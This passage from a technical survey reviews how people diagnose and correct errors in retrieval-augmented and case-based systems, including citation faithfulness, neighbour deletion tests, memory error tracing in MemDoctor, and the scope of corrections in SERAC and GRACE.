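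On two sets of Wikipedia questions, about one cited sentence in seven followed the planted words. The rate was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on web text. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they did not use the control runs that Khan and Bhuyan added. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model that cites the cartoon passage once it contains the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

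van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal activations between the two runs to see which ones controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same entity appeared in the document and in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that citing can run alongside answering instead of following from it.

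A list of retrieved neighbours is more trustworthy than a citation in one respect, because it comes from the retriever and includes no claim about which cases the model used. If a maintainer asks a general model prompted with twenty examples which ones it followed, the answer is such a claim and has the same weakness as a citation.

### Deleting a neighbour and running the question again

The natural reply to the objection is to test for causation directly. Let N be the set of retrieved neighbours and f(q, N) the answer to question q with those neighbours in the input. If

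f(q, N without c) ≠ f(q, N)

then the answer depended on case c. A maintainer who suspects that a mascot case led to the wrong answer can remove it, or swap it for an unrelated case, and see whether the mascot disappears from the query.

If removing a case changes the answer, that is good evidence that the case contributed, but an unchanged answer is not good evidence that it didn't, because other cases may supply the same information. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three contributors who each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so each gets 14 − 14 = 0 credit under this test, although removing all three reduces the score to 0. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a contributor's effect over every order in which the three could join. Only the first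 to join adds anything, and each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 14/3.

Hiding one copy of a fact often leaves the answer unchanged because other copies remain. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested questions about long documents in which the same fact can appear in several places. For 41–56% of the items, hiding one copy didn't change the answer, but hiding every copy did. *CUE-R* (2026), which removes, replaces or duplicates single pieces of retrieved evidence, found that removing two supporting pieces together did far more damage than removing either alone.

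Case memories contain a lot of such repetition. WebQSP's training set has 136 questions with the relation for a person's education, so all twenty neighbours of a question about someone's schooling might contain it. Deleting them one at a time would then suggest that none matters. A maintainer can instead delete all the neighbours that share the suspected relation, which takes one run per relation, whereas testing every subset of the twenty would take over a million runs.

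The test also needs a control. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted any later citation of those passages. The model cited them 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate was not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. The corresponding mistake with a case memory would be to delete a case from the store and attribute the change in the answer to its absence, when the retriever has also moved the twenty-first case into the input. It is better to replace the suspected case within the input and compare the result with that of replacing a neighbour that nobody suspects.

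Adding a case and running the question again is an experiment of the same kind, and every point fix already includes it. If the answer changes, the addition caused the change. But it may not have worked for the reason the maintainer had in mind, because a new case also pushes an old one out of the neighbours, and the old one may have been the problem. If an unrelated case in the same position also repairs the answer, the maintainer's diagnosis was wrong.

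### Whether people find errors this way

Premise 1 also requires that a person can see the fault by reading the neighbours, which Das and colleagues did not test. In the experiment with human helpers, two graduate students in their lab wrote or collected the cases, starting from a list of 94 relations that the correct test queries used and the training set lacked. The students therefore already knew what was missing, whereas a maintainer has to work it out from a wrong answer and twenty neighbours.

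Studies of other tasks give some support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with help from an AI. Showing them two nearest-neighbour examples reliably improved their decisions. Highlighting random words did too, so the improvement may not have come from the examples' content.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, had 98 people judge whether a model had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, a script they didn't know. Each digit came with three neighbours from the training data. People judged correctly 65% of the time with ordinary nearest neighbours and 70% of the time with neighbours chosen to be typical of the predicted digit. They also took less time with the typical neighbours, 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7. The typical neighbours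 were further from the digit being judged, which apparently made a mismatch easier to notice. A retriever picks cases that help the reuse module write a query, and those may not be the best ones for showing a person what went wrong.

How a system presents the evidence also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person had the full article, three retrieved paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model.

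| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy (%) | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 |

Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people who saw the model's explanation accepted far too many answers and missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. The result is still a reason for maintainers to read the stored questions and queries rather than a model's summary of them.

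People also have to look at the retrieved neighbours. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports less overreliance on answers with sources in a question-answering task, but participants opened any of the sources only 22–28% of the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people who checked sources judged better when to rely on an answer, though some overreliance remained. Maintainers are in a better position because they usually know the answer is wrong before they start. They are also experts, unlike most participants in these studies. However, no participant had to find a missing relation in a database query.

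### Tracing errors through an agent's memory

The most detailed recent work on locating such faults concerns assistants that remember past conversations. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, divide the memory of an assistant that handles text and images into four stages and define nine types of error:

| Stage | Types of error | Share of traced failures |
|---|---|---|
| Write a record of each turn | omission, distortion, loss of a visual detail, wrong description of an image | 18% |
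| Update or merge records | loss of information in a merge | 10% |
| Retrieve records for a question | needed record missed, other records distract | 34% |
| Answer | faulty reasoning, invented memory | 38% |

To find where a failure began, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct one and checked whether the answer became correct. This is like the swap test, but it replaces the output of a whole stage instead of a single neighbour. The method located the source of 394 of 467 failures, and 62% of those began before the answer stage.

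They also replaced facts in the records with plausible wrong values. As a control, they reordered the sentences in a copy of the same records and left the facts intact. Replacing a fact made 45% of the answers wrong, compared with 2% in the control. Of the answers that became wrong after a fact was replaced, 97% quoted the faulty record as evidence, so someone who checked the answer against only that record would find that the two agreed. The share of wrong answers rose by 68 percentage points when no other record held the fact and by 10 points when another record did.

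In MemDoctor, the model that built the memory looks for its own errors. The model lists the facts that a question needs and checks whether the retrieved records contain them. If a fact is missing, it searches lower-ranked records and then earlier versions of the records. If the fact is in none of these, the program treats the problem as an error in writing the record and rewrites the record from the original conversation. The program accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in the memory.

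On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 72.71% to 75.63%, and on another from 51.8% to 55.4%. On the first benchmark, the procedure corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 correct ones (3.5%) wrong, because it checked every answer without knowing which were wrong.

An earlier version read the whole record of a failure at once and named the faulty stage. It named the answer stage 74% of the time, and its repairs recovered 32% of failures, compared with 31% from just answering again with step-by-step analysis. A first version that checked the stages separately recovered 60%. This supports checking the possible faults of a case memory one by one, because where an error appears doesn't reliably show where it began.

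Jiang and colleagues also tried telling the model that its answer was wrong. Given up to five rounds on each of 247 planted failures, the model named the right stage in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. It located 68% of omissions but repaired only 30%, while for distortions it located 57% and repaired 67%. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, both in an assistant's memory and in a case memory.

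Distortions were the hardest to detect without feedback, and the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that detecting errors that are consistent across the memory probably requires an outside signal. The equivalent in a case memory would be several stored cases that all use the mascot relation to answer questions about colours. The neighbours would agree with one another, the query would run, and the database would return a mascot. Only someone who knew that the school's colour was crimson, or at least that a mascot isn't a colour, would have a reason to look further.

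## Fixing wrong answers by adding cases: what the experiments found

The school-colours question is a single repair, and the people who built the system chose it. Premise 2 is that someone can write a case that supplies what was missing, and that adding it corrects the answer. Testing this requires taking a set of wrong answers and counting how many are corrected. Das and colleagues ran two such experiments on WebQSP. When they restored cases that they had removed themselves, the model correctly answered about 71% of the questions it had failed. When people had to find or write the cases, it correctly answered about 33%.

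### Removing a relation and restoring it

The first experiment used the relation "people.person.education", which links a person to the records of their schooling. Das and colleagues removed all 136 training questions whose queries contained it and trained CBR-KBQA on the rest. The test set had 86 questions that needed the relation, and the system got all of them wrong. They then added the 136 questions and their queries to the case memory, without changing any weights, and ran the test again. Encoding the questions and rebuilding the index took two seconds.

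The comparison model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that writes queries without seeing any cases. It also failed on all 86 questions. It has no memory to add to, so the researchers fine-tuned it in two ways. One version trained on the 136 questions alone for 100 gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights). The other trained for 300 steps on a mixture of one new question to every two original ones.

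| System | Initial set (%) | 86 held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CBR-KBQA without the 136 cases | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| CBR-KBQA with the cases added, no training | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Transformer trained without the 136 questions | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer fine-tuned on the new questions only | 1.3 | 76.3 |
| Transformer fine-tuned on new and original questions | 53.1 | 57.6 |

The initial set is presumably the rest of the test questions, which don't need the relation. CBR-KBQA's accuracy on that set stayed the same, and its accuracy on questions that need the restored relation rose to about the level it had on the other questions. The reuse module was copying a relation name that was not in its training data.

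The transformer trained only on the new questions, though, scored highest on the new relation. It led CBR-KBQA by 5.7 points, which is about five of the 86 questions and could be chance. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that adding cases conveys a new relation better than training does. Adding cases did avoid the drop from 59.6% to 1.3% that training on the new questions alone caused on the original ones. Mixing the original questions into the training prevented most of that drop. If the initial set has 1,553 questions, training on the mixture gained about 50 correct answers on the new relation and lost about 100 on the initial set.

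The two systems also started ten points apart, so their final scores are not directly comparable. Comparing how much each score changed is fairer, but those changes depend on how well Das and colleagues chose and tuned the transformer. In another of their tests, a model without cases reached 67.2%.

This result covers one relation in one dataset, and that relation had unusually many examples. WebQSP has 661 relations and only 2,798 training questions, so few relations can have 136 examples. The restored cases also came from the same collection as the test questions, so close matches in wording were likely. A maintainer who has just discovered a missing relation has no such set of examples to add.

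### Finding and writing the missing cases

The second experiment is closer to that situation. It used the 79 test questions that needed the 94 relations missing from the training set. CBR-KBQA answered none of them. The two graduate students who supplied cases first searched SimpleQuestions, a collection of over 100,000 questions that each need only one fact, and found 292 that used a missing relation. When the collection had no questions for a relation, they read the relation's description in Freebase and wrote questions and queries themselves, which added another 72 cases. The 364 cases averaged 3.87 per relation.

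With these cases in memory, the system gave exactly the right list of answers to 32.9% of the questions, and F1 rose from 0 to 36.4. It still got about two thirds of the questions wrong, even though the person who added the cases knew exactly which relations were missing.

Das and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to adding fewer cases, since the first experiment added 136 for one relation. This is plausible because more cases cover more ways of asking a question, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Every case added here was simple, so the reuse module had more to do. The 79 questions had 94 missing relations, so some questions needed two or more, and the retriever had to find a case for each relation.

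The cases may also have been poorer matches. One pairs the hand-written question "What is the Mexican Peso called?" with the relation for a currency's code, but someone who wants the code is unlikely to word it that way. Das and colleagues also print the same Freebase identifier for the Mexican peso and for Siamese cats, so at least one of the two examples is wrong as printed.

Das and colleagues don't report a test that restored only four of the 136 education questions, which would have separated the effect of the number of cases from the effect of their quality. A maintainer would next try adding a second round of cases, but they also don't report how many of the remaining failures that would have fixed.

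### A hundred examples of a new domain

In *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation*, Pasupat, Zhang and Guu (2021) tested the idea on a larger change. Their system, CASPER, converts requests to a digital assistant, such as "do I have any reminders for today?", into a nested set of labels that a program can act on. A case is a request with its labels. CASPER retrieves five cases and passes them, with the new request, to a fine-tuned T5 model.

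Pasupat and colleagues trained the model with one domain left out, such as alarms or music, and then added 100 examples of that domain to the index. They did this for each of five domains. In a second condition, they also made the 100 examples available during training. The figures are average percentages of requests with exactly the right labels. T5 without retrieval cannot use the index, so its first score is its accuracy with no examples of the new domain.

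| Model | New domain, examples added to the index only | Other domains, same condition | New domain, examples also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without retrieval | 5.65 | 82.73 | 70.70 |
| CASPER, real labels | 39.15 | 84.07 | 73.32 |
| CASPER, real and scrambled labels | 43.90 | 83.87 | 72.74 |
| CASPER, scrambled labels only | 53.79 | 79.22 | 63.06 |

Adding the examples to the index helped a lot, and standard CASPER, the version with both kinds of labels, stayed slightly ahead of T5 on the other domains. But training on the same 100 examples helped much more. Performance on the new domain also remained far below that on the old ones, whereas performance on CBR-KBQA's restored relation had caught up. A new domain introduces many labels at once, so each has only a few examples.

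Pasupat and colleagues taught their model to copy labels from retrieved cases by scrambling the labels during training. They replaced label names with random numbers, different in every example, so that the model couldn't memorise them. The more of this training a model had, the better it used cases from a new domain. The version trained only on scrambled labels did worse in the familiar domains, where memorised labels are useful. CBR-KBQA had no such training, and its penalty for departing from the prediction made without cases discouraged it from relying on retrieved cases.

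Pasupat and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 for the alarm domain after its initial training. When they used only the new examples, T5 lost accuracy on the old domains, as the transformer in the WebQSP experiment did. When they mixed in old training data, the loss disappeared, and T5 overtook CASPER on the new domain after processing 512 examples. This weakens the impression from WebQSP that mixed training must have a drawback. Pasupat and colleagues argue for the index mainly on speed and convenience. A developer sees the result of a change immediately, can use the updated index while waiting for a fully retrained model, and can give each client a separate index with one shared model.

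For corrections such as point fixes, a developer can also put a special word, or tag, in front of a retrieved example to make the model follow the example's structure more closely. On a test set where every retrieved example had the right structure, the tag raised accuracy from 89.3% to 93.0%. On ordinary requests it lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 80.6%, because retrieved examples don't always have a structure the model should follow. In one deliberately bad pairing, the request was "call Nicholas and Natasha" and the tagged example asked for a chicken spaghetti recipe. The model returned a search for recipes with Nicholas and Natasha as ingredients.

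In a last experiment, Pasupat and colleagues split each of ten labels into two and replaced the index with relabelled examples. T5, which had no access to the index, fell from 83.3% to 69.6%, while CASPER fell only from 84.5% to 81.2%. CASPER could therefore often use a label from the cases instead of one it had learned, although this required a relabelled copy of the whole training set rather than a few added cases.

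### Storing clarifications, facts and verdicts

Writing a full solution requires knowing the query language. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) instead stored clarifications for GPT-3 that ordinary users can supply. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 had answered "wood" because it interpreted "similar to" as "sounds like". In *MemPrompt*, the model outputs its interpretation of the question along with its answer, so a user who doesn't know the answer can still see the misunderstanding and reply that "similar to" refers to meaning. The system stores the question with this clarification and adds the clarification to later questions that resemble it.

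With simulated users, the share of requests that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98% for questions about words and from 77% to 90% for unscrambling words. On judgments about everyday ethical situations, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when the feedback named a moral category and from 34.4% to 45.2% when the feedback was a sentence.

The word requests came in only five kinds, such as synonyms and definitions, phrased in various ways, so one clarification could serve a large share of later questions. Ethical situations that call for the same clarification can look very different. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party are both lies to authority. An ordinary retriever brought accuracy on the sentence version to only 38.5%, compared with 45.2% for a retriever that first predicts the clarification and then searches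 for the nearest stored one. For unscrambling, filling the prompt with recent clarifications worked as well as selective retrieval (91%), though the prompts were about three times as expensive.

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) stored facts instead. Their system, TeachMe, answers a multiple-choice science question with a short argument whose premises the user can reject. If it answers that a magnet can attract a penny, the user can add that pennies are made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper. TeachMe saves both facts and can retrieve them later for a question about a copper pan.

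TeachMe's accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on the OBQA benchmark and from 73.6% to 75.9% on the QuaRTz benchmark after it received simulated feedback on the training questions it got wrong. The same underlying model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, without building arguments, so some of the gain only made up for the accuracy lost by building them.

The net figure for OBQA also combines many changes in both directions. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report that 74 of the 500 test answers went from wrong to right. The total number of right answers rose by only 22, so about 52 must have gone from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 of the improved answers, about a quarter had changed because an irrelevant fact happened to shift the scores toward the right answer, and such facts can evidently shift scores toward a wrong answer too.

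Eight colleagues at the researchers' institute then tried teaching TeachMe. Each corrected its answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and TeachMe then answered 26 other questions that depended on the same five facts. Accuracy on those 26 rose from 38% to 55%. Across all users, 41 answers became right and 7 became wrong. One of the seven questions asked what uses gills to breathe water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but switched to penguins after retrieving a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

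Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 questions that the model still answered wrongly despite the feedback. In 54% of them, the memory contained the needed fact but the retriever missed it, and in 24% nobody had supplied the fact. Their retriever searched by shared words, a cruder method than CBR-KBQA's trained retriever, but the results still show that writing the right correction is often not enough.

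Yin and Leake presented a system called PRIM at a workshop in August 2026, in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*. The user only has to give a one-word verdict on each response, right or wrong, which PRIM stores with the question and the response. After a wrong response, the model adds its own explanation of the error. For each new question, PRIM retrieves the most similar earlier exchange and puts it in the prompt.

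Yin and Leake tested six models, mostly small or a few years old, on school-level questions in history, science and mathematics. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, stayed level in two and fell in two, but only four of the changes were statistically significant. The largest was phi-4's rise in mathematics from 78.8% to 90.9%. GPT-3.5's accuracy in science fell from 66.9% to 64.3%.

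In another version, the model gets a second attempt, and the memory keeps only exchanges that end in a correct answer. This version did significantly better than the single-verdict version in three combinations. In history, it helped GPT-4.1-nano correctly answer 23 questions that the model had missed without a memory. The total rose by only 11, so the model must have missed 12 questions that it had answered correctly without a memory. Most gains were small, perhaps because a verdict on one exam question seldom contains information that helps answer the next. Yin and Leake have not yet compared PRIM with fine-tuning on the same answers.

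### Asking the corrected questions again

A correction should at least fix the question that prompted it. Cook and colleagues tested whether it does, using their text-to-SQL agents, which ran on GPT-4o. For each of the 11 databases in the BIRD benchmark's development set, they used half of the questions for practice and held back the rest. A model playing the expert saw the correct query and gave feedback until the agent's query was right or the conversation reached 25 steps. The agent then tried the practice questions again with its memory but without the expert.

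The experiments covered two designs. One used a fixed procedure that placed up to three similar solved questions in the prompt. The other planned its own steps and searches. The table gives the percentage of queries with the right result, averaged over three runs.

| Memory | Fixed procedure, practice questions | Fixed procedure, new questions | Own planning, practice questions | Own planning, new questions |
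|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, no feedback | 35.1 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| While the expert gave feedback | 92.0 | – | 91.3 | – |
| Solved question–SQL pairs | 77.4 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 49.4 |
| Pairs and lessons | 64.5 | 43.7 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| Pairs, lessons and subtasks | – | – | 81.3 | 49.5 |
| All of these and database facts | – | – | 81.7 | 51.3 |

On the practice questions, memory more than doubled accuracy with most designs, but no design kept all the gains from the expert's feedback. With the fixed procedure and plain pairs, accuracy fell from 92.0% with the expert to 77.4% without the expert. If the agent still correctly answered every question it could answer at the start, about a quarter of the corrected errors came back, or about a sixth with the fullest memory.

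This is a surprising amount of forgetting for a system that stores the exact question with the correct query. A plain cache of queries would have kept the full 92.0%. In the fixed procedure, the retriever probably didn't cause the loss, because a repeated question has the highest possible similarity to its stored copy. More likely, GPT-4o had the right query in its prompt and wrote a different one. Cook and colleagues' instructions also told the agent to refine its query after writing it, which may have made some correctly copied queries wrong. They observed that the agents that planned their own steps could recognise when a retrieved question was the same as the current one.

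The written lessons lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 64.5% with the fixed procedure but raised it slightly when the agent planned its own steps. Cook and colleagues' breakdown of errors partly explains this. Plain pairs were better at preventing mistakes in SQL details, such as filters, while lessons helped with larger decisions, such as how to join tables. A lesson in the prompt can apparently make a model less likely to copy details from the solved example.

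### New questions about the same databases

For the half of the questions the agent had never practised on, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 47.0% with the fixed procedure and plain pairs, and from 32.4% to 51.3% when the agent had the fullest memory and did its own planning. Corrections therefore helped with questions other than the ones that prompted them, but the agent still got about half of the new questions wrong.

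Not all of that gain comes from correcting errors. The comparison is with an empty memory, and probably more than a third of the stored pairs came from questions the agent could already answer. Those pairs also show the model which tables and columns to use. However, Cook and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the share of new questions that had a practice question relying on the same piece of expert knowledge. The expert in the experiment was always right, but a real one would sometimes give vague or mistaken feedback.

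Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSM*, tested whether the form of a stored item matters. Their agent saves records of how it explored a database, and these records contain no human corrections. On a small sample of Spider 2.0 Lite, a harder text-to-SQL benchmark, accuracy was 25% both without records and with raw ones. With the same kind of records sorted under headings, accuracy was 50%, and the agent needed about 16 steps per question instead of 23. So a maintainer who saves an entire debugging session may gain nothing from it until someone extracts the useful part.

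*MIRA*, the memory of SQL repairs, is also designed to extract the useful part of a correction. Suppose an earlier correction made three changes to a query: it required each customer to have an order, counted each customer only once, and left out inactive customers. If a new query has only the double-counting error, copying all three changes would wrongly remove customers from the result. To separate the changes, the program has a model repair the original wrong query until the query returns the same result as the confirmed correction. The program then undoes one group of related edits at a time, and stores a group as a separate memory item only if undoing it makes the query conflict with what the question asked for.

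The net gain in accuracy from such repairs is

ΔEX = (N_fix − N_reg) / M

where N_fix is the number of wrong queries that the program corrected, N_reg the number of right queries that it spoiled, and M the number of queries. Across 1,785 queries that three text-to-SQL systems had written for 14 databases, the program corrected 261 and spoiled 18, a net gain of 13.6 points. On BIRD the gain was 16.5 points, and on a second benchmark, ScienceBenchmark, it was 8.8.

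Those gains are relative to each system's first attempt, so they include any improvement that would have come from revising the query without a memory. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of memory from the effect of revision. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could revise each wrong query up to seven times. After every attempt, the model received feedback on whether the result was right, along with any error message from the database. One version kept nothing from earlier questions, while another, MERIT, could also retrieve repairs that had succeeded or failed on them.

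| Benchmark | First attempt (%) | Revision without memory (%) | Revision with MERIT's memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 58.90 | 66.34 | 69.79 |
| BIRD | 38.40 | 47.35 | 48.44 |

Most of the improvement came from retrying with feedback. The memory added 3.5 points on Spider, an easier text-to-SQL benchmark, and 1.1 on BIRD, where the statistical evidence for any gain was weaker. A larger model might make better use of its memory, and it is harder to improve on a baseline that already gets feedback on its errors. But comparing a memory with a single first attempt can easily overstate the memory's benefit, because another attempt would have fixed some of the same errors anyway.

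MERIT also sorts past repairs by type of error and by whether they worked. Vo and colleagues could not show that sorting worked better than retrieving from one unsorted store. On BIRD, a memory of the model's written reflections on its failures reached 51.2%, higher than MERIT, but used much more computation. Repairs to earlier queries on the same database gave the most consistent benefit.

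## Which other questions a correction should change

A correction can fix one answer and spoil another, as happened when TeachMe changed its answer from salmon to penguins. Premise 3 is that a new case changes only the answers it should, so testing the premise requires a way to tell which answers should change.

### Where the scope of a correction ends

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a correction as the questions whose right answer the correction affects. In the paper's example, the stored question is "Who is the UK PM?" and the stored answer is "Boris Johnson", which was right at the time. A rewording such as "Who is Britain's prime minister?" is clearly in scope, and a question about which continent a mountain is on clearly isn't.

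Other questions are harder to classify as in or out of scope. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is in scope because its answer, the UK, follows from the correction that he is the UK PM. A program that repeats "Boris Johnson" gets it wrong. "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is also in scope, and its answer is "false". Mitchell and colleagues call these hard in-scope examples because they take some reasoning. "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" is a hard out-of-scope example because it is worded almost like the stored question, but its answer should stay the same.

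Taken literally, the definition covers only corrections that reflect a change in the world. If Johnson has just replaced May as prime minister, the true answers to several questions have changed. But if Johnson was in office all along and the model had it wrong, the correction changes no true answers. A better definition is that a question is in scope if its right answer depends on the fact that the correction states. The boundary is still unclear, because the prime minister's age, spouse and predecessor all depend on who the prime minister is. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. In practice, they define it with examples of questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should not.

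The scope of a correction also depends on what the maintainer stores. Mitchell and colleagues store a fact, while a case in CBR-KBQA stores a way to query the database. For example, if the model used the wrong relation for prime ministers, the maintainer could add a case with the right one.

| Later question | After storing the fact | After storing the query |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the British government? | should use the correction | should use the new relation |
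| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? | should use the correction | should use the new relation in the other direction |
| Who is the prime minister of Canada? | should stay the same | should use the new relation |
| Who is the British monarch? | should stay the same | should stay the same |

The corrected query also applies to the Canadian question, although the corrected fact does not. Das and colleagues mask entity names so that the retriever will match questions like these two. In a memory of facts, such matches would be a serious fault. For a case memory, the difficult out-of-scope questions sound similar but need a different relation, such as a school's mascot instead of its colours.

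### Filling every place, or checking first

CBR-KBQA always gives the reuse module the 20 nearest cases, however distant they are, without checking whether a new case applies. A new case can therefore displace an old one for any question near it.

There is a limit to the damage, though. If the new case is not among a question's 20 neighbours, the reuse module receives the same input as before and, as long as it generates its output without randomness, writes the same query. For a single added case, therefore,

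drawdown ≤ the share of out-of-scope questions that retrieve the new case

A new case is usually retrieved for only a small share of questions. On WebQSP, the model retrieves 20 cases for each of the 1,639 test questions, which makes 32,780 retrievals from a memory of 2,798 cases. The average case is therefore retrieved for about 12 test questions. Some cases will be retrieved for many more, but a maintainer can run the retriever alone to find out which questions a new case is retrieved for.

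Changing a model's weights gives the maintainer no such list. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that weight edits tend to disturb facts whose embeddings resemble that of the edited fact, even when the facts are unrelated. With the best existing editing method, 16.51% of unrelated facts suffered what they call severe consequences.

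Mitchell and colleagues' system, SERAC, checks whether a stored correction applies to a question before using it. It leaves the original model (the base model) unchanged and adds a memory of corrections, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. The scope classifier is a small network that estimates the probability that a correction applies to the question. The counterfactual model is another network, often smaller than the base model, that answers the question as if the correction were true.

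For a question x, the classifier gives each stored correction z a score g(z, x) between 0 and 1. Write z\* for the correction with the highest score and β for that score. Then:

answer = h(z\*, x) if β ≥ 0.5

answer = f_base(x) if β < 0.5

Here h is the counterfactual model and f_base is the base model. If the correction about Johnson scores 0.97 on "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", the counterfactual model answers. If no correction scores above 0.2 on the Canadian question, the base model answers as it would have without a memory.

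Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of corrections and questions, labelled as in scope or out of scope. They trained the counterfactual model separately, on in-scope pairs only. In most of their experiments the classifier compares embeddings, as CBR-KBQA's retriever does, but it has also learned how similar a question must be to a correction to count as in scope.

### How well the check worked

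Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success, on which a perfect system scores 1, and drawdown, on which it scores 0. Drawdown depends heavily on which out-of-scope questions the test contains. Random questions seldom resemble the correction, so even an imprecise method can leave their answers unchanged.

Mitchell and colleagues used two tests, both of which applied ten corrections at once to T5-large, a model with 770 million weights. Each test mixed questions that a correction should affect (in scope) with questions that it shouldn't (out of scope). In the ordinary test, the in-scope questions were rewordings of the corrected question and the out-of-scope questions were random. The hard test added true-or-false questions and logical consequences to the in-scope set, and drew its out-of-scope questions from those most similar to the corrected one. For example, after a correction about the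 type of ship that USS Lawrence was, the test included an out-of-scope question about USS Sumner.

| Method | Edit success, ordinary | Drawdown, ordinary | Edit success, hard | Drawdown, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.028 |
| Cache of corrected answers | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.515 | 0.132 |
| MEND (a network that computes weight changes) | 0.823 | 0.187 | 0.478 | 0.255 |
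| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.321 | 0.109 |

On the ordinary test, the cache did nearly as well as SERAC because a reworded question has the same answer as the original. It failed on about half of the hard in-scope questions, which often need a different answer. A version of SERAC that gave the correction to the base model instead of a counterfactual model had much lower edit success but about the same drawdown (0.027 on the hard test), so the low drawdown comes from checking whether a correction applies to the question.

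SERAC also lost very little when the number of corrections rose to 75, but MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success at that number. Mitchell and colleagues ran that test only on ordinary questions, and a memory of 75 corrections is still small.

When the two networks were tested separately on hard in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. Deciding whether a correction applied was therefore harder than using it, and produced about eleven times as many errors.

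The classifier was right on 96.7% of hard out-of-scope questions. Its mistakes are likely to produce wrong answers, because the counterfactual model could answer only 4.2% of such questions correctly.

In an even harder fact-checking test, the corrections were statements from revised Wikipedia articles, and the system had to judge related claims. SERAC scored 0.877 on edit success and 0.051 on drawdown, while the other methods did little better than chance. The classifier wrongly applied corrections to 29.4% of the hard out-of-scope claims. For claims in scope, the counterfactual model made more errors than the classifier (12.5% versus 9.1%), so the classifier isn't always the weaker part.

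Many of these claims differed only in a number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an embedding may not reliably distinguish 105,000 coronavirus deaths from 111,000. Drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074 with a classifier that read the correction and the claim together. This classifier also raised edit success on the hard question-answering test from 0.921 to 0.983, but it has to read every stored correction again for each new question. CBR-KBQA's retriever also encodes each question separately, so it may miss small differences in wording.

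### A radius around each correction

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, determine which questions a correction affects without training a classifier. When the model makes an error, their system, GRACE, stores a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that represents the question at one layer of the network. The value is a replacement for the next layer's output, which GRACE trains in 100 small steps until the model gives the right answer. If a new question's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes that key's value. Otherwise the network runs as usual.

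The radii change as corrections accumulate. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, new keys have a radius of 1, and the first correction is at 0. The next error is at 1.5, where a new key's range would overlap with the first. If both errors have the same correct answer, GRACE keeps a single key and increases its radius to 2, which covers the new question. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a key at 1.5 and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. A question at 0.9 used to get the first correction and now gets the second, so a new correction can apply to questions that an older one used to cover.

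A larger starting radius covers more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections in sequence to a small T5 model. Afterwards, the model's F1 score was 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original test questions, down from 0.72. With fine-tuning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many of the errors shared an answer with a nearby one.

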